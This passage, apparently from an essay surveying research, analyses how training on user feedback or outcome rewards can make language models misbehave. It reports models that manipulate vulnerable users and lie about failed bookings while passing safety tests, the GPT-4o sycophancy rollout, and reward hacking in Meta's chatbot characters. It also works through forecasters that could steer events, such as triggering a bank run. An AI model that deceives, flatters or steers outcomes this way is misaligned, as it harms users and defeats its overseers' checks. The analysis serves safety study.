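In these experiments the model had to please a majority or a single juror, but a chatbot talks to each user separately, so it can learn to treat users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that simulated users gave its replies.

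In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drugs or violence. Only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% proper advice. The same pattern appeared in a further test where the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

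A hypothetical example shows why training would produce this strategy. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 20%, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 90%.

| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Advise everyone honestly | 88.6% |
| Encourage only the vulnerable 2% | 90.0% |

Giving everyone honest advice earns nearly as much positive feedback as targeting vulnerable users, but training continues as long as feedback can improve at all. The resulting harm is hard to find. An inspector reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference between the targeting model and the original.

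Williams and colleagues assumed that some users reward harmful replies, and built this into their simulation. Their results therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. They argue that a small minority is plausible, which seems reasonable for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

One of two attempted remedies was to mix standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

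The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one setting it made the problem harder to see. In that setting, a booking assistant's software had failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Ordinary training taught the assistant to say that the booking had gone through. With the filter, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

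### ChatGPT in April 2025

Six months after that paper, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, caused it to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

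OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

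Audience feedback can favor flattery even if nobody wants it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher if only the main signal counts, but the flattering one scores higher overall once thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the evaluation and A/B results, which it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked in the short term.

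The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even small changes. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* includes a comment from Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, that using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

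This is the best evidence that the problem can occur outside a simulation, and OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. But the company changed several things at once and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Meta's chatbot characters

Meta has published a longer record of training on engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared eight new versions with their predecessors in week-long A/B tests, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much active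 users did.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. It found such signals noisy and used these two predictions only to select examples for the chat model to imitate.

Version 12 was the one failure. Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, an unusually high win rate, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. When real users tried version 12, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. It also used far more emojis than before. This was reward hacking, as in AdLlama's training, and Meta now tries to keep a new version's win rate on the reward model below 65%.

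These tests strongly support the second premise but provide little evidence about honesty. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which could mean more flattery or just friendlier characters. The main quality measures that Nie and colleagues list cover things like tone, refusals and formatting, but not whether the characters flatter or mislead users.

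### Flattery that was already there

A model that flatters users may not have learned to do so from ratings. Yang and colleagues tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates example answers, and then learns from pairs of better and worse answers. One test measured how often the model, given two options, chose the one that matched the user's stated opinion.

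| Model | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference pairs | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the sycophantic agreement was present before preference training. Across three tests, preference training made the models more sycophantic in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo's largest increase after the first stage came in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify and did not use human approval.

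This is a good reason not to blame all sycophancy on audience feedback. But it doesn't rule out the thumbs-up button as a cause, because these models learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from their own users' clicks. ChatGPT also became noticeably more sycophantic from one version to the next, and flattery learned in the early stages of training can't fully explain that change.

### What each remedy fixes

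Each of the three premises suggests a different intervention. A developer can change what the audience rewards, check the content separately, or train less hard on the reward.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or reflective ratings | Approval that people would later regret | Harm that users never discover |
| Separate checks on truth | False claims that a checker can compare with a source | Flattery, pressure and misleading omissions |
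| Limits on optimisation | Exploitation of errors in a reward model | Flattery that the audience really does prefer |

Delayed ratings address the mistake OpenAI described in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which was focusing too much on short-term feedback. If the booking assistant's users gave their ratings at the airport, lying about a booking would no longer improve its ratings. But a user whom the assistant had talked out of the trip would never learn about the software error, and might even be grateful for the advice. Late ratings are also scarcer, since many people won't answer a question about last month's chat.

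A deeper objection is that rewarding a model for how users feel a month later gives it an incentive to influence them throughout that month. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training methods improve. Asking people to reflect before they rate, perhaps after showing them a second opinion, avoids some of this risk. None of these studies tested delayed or reflective ratings, so the case for both is still theoretical.

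The evidence for separate checks is stronger. In the Old Bailey trials, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable tactic that a judge model found. After 200 training steps, the models used 55% to 57% fewer such tactics than before training, and up to 72% fewer if they had started with clean examples from a stronger model. They were less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. The same judge imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what that judge detects.

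The effectiveness of a check for fabrication depends on where it is applied. Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise fabricated evidence, and the models became almost perfect at it but used nearly as many unacceptable tactics as before, because recognising a fabrication was not rewarded when they were addressing the juror. A publisher could apply a check outside training by comparing every number in a generated post with the article and rejecting any post that contains a number not in the article. This would have caught the false death toll in El and Zou's experiment, whatever the model had learned.

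Limits on optimisation suit failures like Meta's version 12, where the reward model's score diverged from users' behaviour, but are less useful when the reward itself favours dishonesty. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained bargaining agents to maximise their own gains, with a penalty much like AdLlama's for moving too far from the original model. The agents still became more deceptive. Stopping early may not help much either, since Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

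Yang and colleagues also recommend removing sycophantic examples from the earlier stages of training. This should help with flattery that a model learns before anyone rates its output, but the Old Bailey models lost most of the benefit of clean examples once persuasion was the only goal. Wei and colleagues got their best balance of honesty and persuasiveness by combining clean examples, clear instructions and penalties. Even then, it was easier to stop the models from pressuring the juror than from distorting the evidence.

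## AI forecasters whose forecasts are made public

A model trained on clicks or ratings learns what its audience likes. Developers score a forecasting model against actual outcomes, so flattery doesn't improve its score. But if people act on its forecasts, the model may be able to improve its score by influencing those outcomes.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has already published AI forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts and written reasoning from three companies' AI systems beside forecasts from experts and from users of the forecasting site Metaculus.

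### How AI compared with people in 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a gap that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten.

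AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest among human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in late August. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that they finished first and second in September.

Another contest, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts were made in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for that difference.

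Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants can see a recent price for each. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. On a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 50 points, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have earned 70.9.

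These baseline models evidently get much of their accuracy from traders. That can create a loop if traders treat an AI's forecast as independent evidence. In one test in *ForecastGym* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash moved its forecast about halfway to the market price after seeing it. Suppose such a model would forecast 70% without seeing the price, and the price is 50 cents. Its published forecast is 60%, and traders move the price to 60 cents. Its next forecast is 65%, and traders move the price again. As this repeats, the price ends up near 70 cents, although nobody has learned anything since the first forecast.

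Market prices can also influence AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market trackers "will move when the market moves", even when the market is overreacting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in criticizing AI ones, but the objection is sound for any system that relies heavily on the market price.

### Three rewards for a forecaster

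Developers can reward a forecaster for matching the outcome, for matching the market price or for making money.

The Brier score, the average squared error, is the usual measure of how well forecasts match outcomes. Suppose a model estimates that an event has a 60% chance. If it reports 60%, its expected squared error is 0.24. Reporting 50% raises this to 0.25, and reporting 80% raises it to 0.28. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

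*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative of this squared error as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. In *AlphaBet* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model to search the news and make forecasts at several dates before each event. On later events, it picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training.

A single outcome can be misleading feedback, because a model that correctly gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six still gets a poor score whenever a six comes up. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) therefore trained small models to match the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. Even the smallest came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. When Levy trained models on outcomes instead, they learned to answer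 50% to every question, though Levy later wrote that a weakness in the training method may have contributed to this.

A model trained on market prices can also learn traders' mistakes. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that prices may reflect herding or thin trading. Training on outcomes avoids these errors but gives the model noisier feedback.

The more accurate of two forecasters can lose money while the other profits. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance, but its contract costs 50 cents. Model A forecasts 45% and model B forecasts 90%. A is more accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.2625 against B's 0.33. But A buys No for 50 cents when it is worth 40, losing 10 cents on average, while B buys Yes for 50 cents when it is worth 60, gaining 10 cents on average.

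*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) notes that forecasters who are on average more accurate than the market often fail to profit. In *ForecastGym*, four models following a simple trading rule lost an average of 11 to 14 cents per dollar when they sold at the next recorded price. Some companies say they do far better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

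### Where honest scoring fails

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper that states this assumption. When people react to a forecast, the forecaster can also lower its expected error by making the event easier to predict. With the mild bandwagon effect used earlier, *f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, publishing 62.5% therefore scores slightly better than publishing the self-consistent 57.1%.

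A stronger reaction makes the dishonesty much larger. If *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, the only self-consistent forecast is 50%, and its expected error of 0.25 is the worst possible. The best forecasts are 0% and 100%, each with an expected error of 0.20. A forecaster can therefore get the best score by saying 0%, even though it can calculate that the event would then have a 20% chance of happening.

With the S-shaped reaction, the forecaster can score well without misreporting. Its expected error is 0.25 at the self-consistent forecast of 50%, but 0.09 at the self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90%. Rewarding accuracy therefore gives the forecaster an incentive to make the result nearly certain, but no incentive to prefer either result.

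Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example much like Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast *p* is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

so the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the best reassuring forecast is about 3%, with an expected error of 0.078. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 94.6% and the expected error falls to 0.054. An AI that cared only about its score would start the run.

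These examples aren't unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reactions to a forecast make the only self-consistent forecast score worse than another. They also showed that if the reaction is smooth and drawn at random from a broad enough range, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

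Earlier writers raised the problem less formally. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a prediction machine that might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Stuart Armstrong's *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad* (2019) argues that an accurate forecast can do any amount of harm, since a forecast that causes the disaster it predicts is still correct. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, treats language models as predictors of text and lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the risks of asking them about the future.

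### A forecaster with money at stake

Rewarding profit can produce a much larger distortion than rewarding accuracy. The table uses the mild bandwagon effect and assumes that readers keep believing the forecaster whatever it publishes. It also assumes that traders bought their contracts before publication and hold them until the event is over.

| Reward | Best forecast to publish | True chance afterwards |
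|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between forecast and true chance | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Smallest squared error against the outcome | 62.5% | 58.75% |
| Profit on Yes contracts bought at 57 cents | 100% | 70% |
| Profit on No contracts bought at 43 cents | 0% | 40% |

The Yes buyer expects to make 13 cents a contract and the No buyer 17 cents. A reader who sees only the forecast can't tell which reward produced it. Many readers would probably distrust a forecast of 100% in a close race, so a real trader would do better to exaggerate more believably.

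A reward for matching the price can also fail if the developer records the price after the forecast is published. Levy recorded prices before the models made their forecasts, so the models couldn't influence the prices. If a developer used the next day's price instead, a public forecaster could score well by persuading traders. If traders adopted its forecasts, every forecast would match the price, however wrong it was about the event.

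### Markets that guide decisions

Some organisations might use forecasts to choose what to do. In a decision market, traders bet on how well each option would turn out, and the organisation picks the option with the best forecast. It cancels bets on the others because nobody will find out how those would have gone. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) summarises Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's result that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no interest in the decision itself can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

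Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher market forecast. It pays traders for reducing the squared error of the forecast for the product it launches. Product A has an 80% chance of success and the market says 75%. Product B has a 70% chance and the market says 40%. A trader who corrects both forecasts gets A launched and earns 0.05² = 0.0025 points on average. If the trader leaves A alone and pushes B to 76%, the company launches B, the worse product, and the trader earns 0.30² − 0.06² = 0.0864 points on average, about 35 times as much.

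Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposed solution in which the organisation sometimes chooses at random. Traders then have a reason to be accurate about every option, because any option might be chosen. But a company would sometimes have to launch a product it believes is worse, and it would be hard to justify choosing a medical treatment this way.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep a forecast secret until the event is over, which stops the forecaster from steering anyone with it but also stops anyone from using it.

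Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a compromise in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where an oracle is an AI that answers questions but takes no other action. Developers ask the oracle what will happen if nobody reads its answer, hide a few answers at random, and score only those. The oracle earns no reward for the answers people read, so it gains nothing by using them to influence readers.

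Training an oracle only on forecasts that were hidden from readers has two drawbacks. If developers hide one forecast in twenty, they can train on only 5% of them. The published forecasts also predict what would happen if nobody read them. Suppose a candidate would have a 50% chance of winning without any published forecast. The oracle forecasts 50%, voters read it, and a mild bandwagon effect raises the true chance to 55%. The forecasts to hide must also be chosen at random. If an editor hid forecasts only when there was little news, the oracle would learn to predict what happens in quiet weeks.

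Developers can instead reward self-consistency by treating the outcome as fixed when they adjust the model. The model then moves toward what happened but gets no credit for having caused it. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that repeatedly retraining a model this way leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Prediction markets also come close to self-consistent forecasts if each trader is small.

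Such training favours neither certainty nor good outcomes. In the bank example, a model that starts at 55% drifts down to 10% with retraining, while one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%. Self-consistent forecasts can also be uninformative, as Perdomo showed with forecasts that stayed near 50% and explained none of the variation in outcomes.

A third possibility is a better scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the developer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to it. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They also proved that no proper scoring rule can give the same guarantee for questions with three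 or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, offers a simpler class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a model that also includes audits.

### Whether current systems could learn to steer

An AI forecaster will learn to steer events only if three conditions hold:

- Its forecasts change the outcome.
- Its reward depends on what happens after publication.
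- It can discover the connection between the two, by trial and error or by reasoning.

| System | Changes the outcome? | Rewarded for what follows? | Can discover the connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past events | No | No | There is none to find |
| Contest bot | Rarely | Yes, through scores and prizes | Unlikely |
| Chatbot that quotes market odds | Possibly | Not usually | It has little reward to learn from |
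| AI publisher that has placed bets | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, by reasoning |

Ye and colleagues trained their model on events that were already over, so its training forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to the dangerous case because it trains agents on questions that are still open and rewards them once the outcomes are known. If people acted on the forecasts in the meantime, this training could teach the agents to influence outcomes through their forecasts.

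Contest bots also get their scores after the event, but they mostly forecast things they can't affect. For example, one question in Metaculus's spring contest was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and a bot's forecast won't change that number. Forecasts of elections or bank failures could influence the outcome more, though only if many people noticed them.

Even then, a bot would struggle to learn a weak effect by trial and error. In the mild bandwagon example, 62.5% beats the self-consistent forecast by only about 0.001 in expected squared error. A forecaster would have to publish each number roughly 60,000 times before the difference in average scores was twice its standard error. The S-shaped reaction is much easier to exploit. There, the difference between expected squared errors of 0.25 and 0.09 would be twice its standard error after about nine forecasts of 10%. A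 capable model might not need any trials, since it could learn about these effects from text about bandwagons and bank runs.

A chatbot that tells a voter that a candidate has a 62% chance of winning may influence the voter as much as a broadcaster would. But developers usually reward chatbots for answers that are correct or that users like, and that reward doesn't depend on whether the candidate wins. The chatbot can therefore spread a misleading forecast without any incentive to steer the election.

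An AI publisher that has placed bets could meet all three conditions. It may not need to change the event, because it can buy a contract, publish a forecast that raises the price, and sell. The AI needn't discover this strategy, because its owners can see it as easily as the people who already act to win bets. If the forecast is honest, the profit is a fair return on research, but readers can't judge whether it is honest unless the publisher discloses its bets.

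FutureSearch is the nearest known example. It supplied forecasts to Bright Line Watch and, according to Alexander, also claims to be beating the stock market. Neither source describes it trading on questions it forecasts publicly, and there is no evidence that it has deliberately skewed a forecast.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a real AI forecaster learns to steer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues and Chan offer proofs and simulations. A test could train a model on the accuracy of its forecasts while showing them to players whose choices decide the result of a game. The test would also need a second model, trained the same way, whose forecasts nobody saw. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, so extreme forecasts from the first model alone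 wouldn't prove that it had learned to influence the players.
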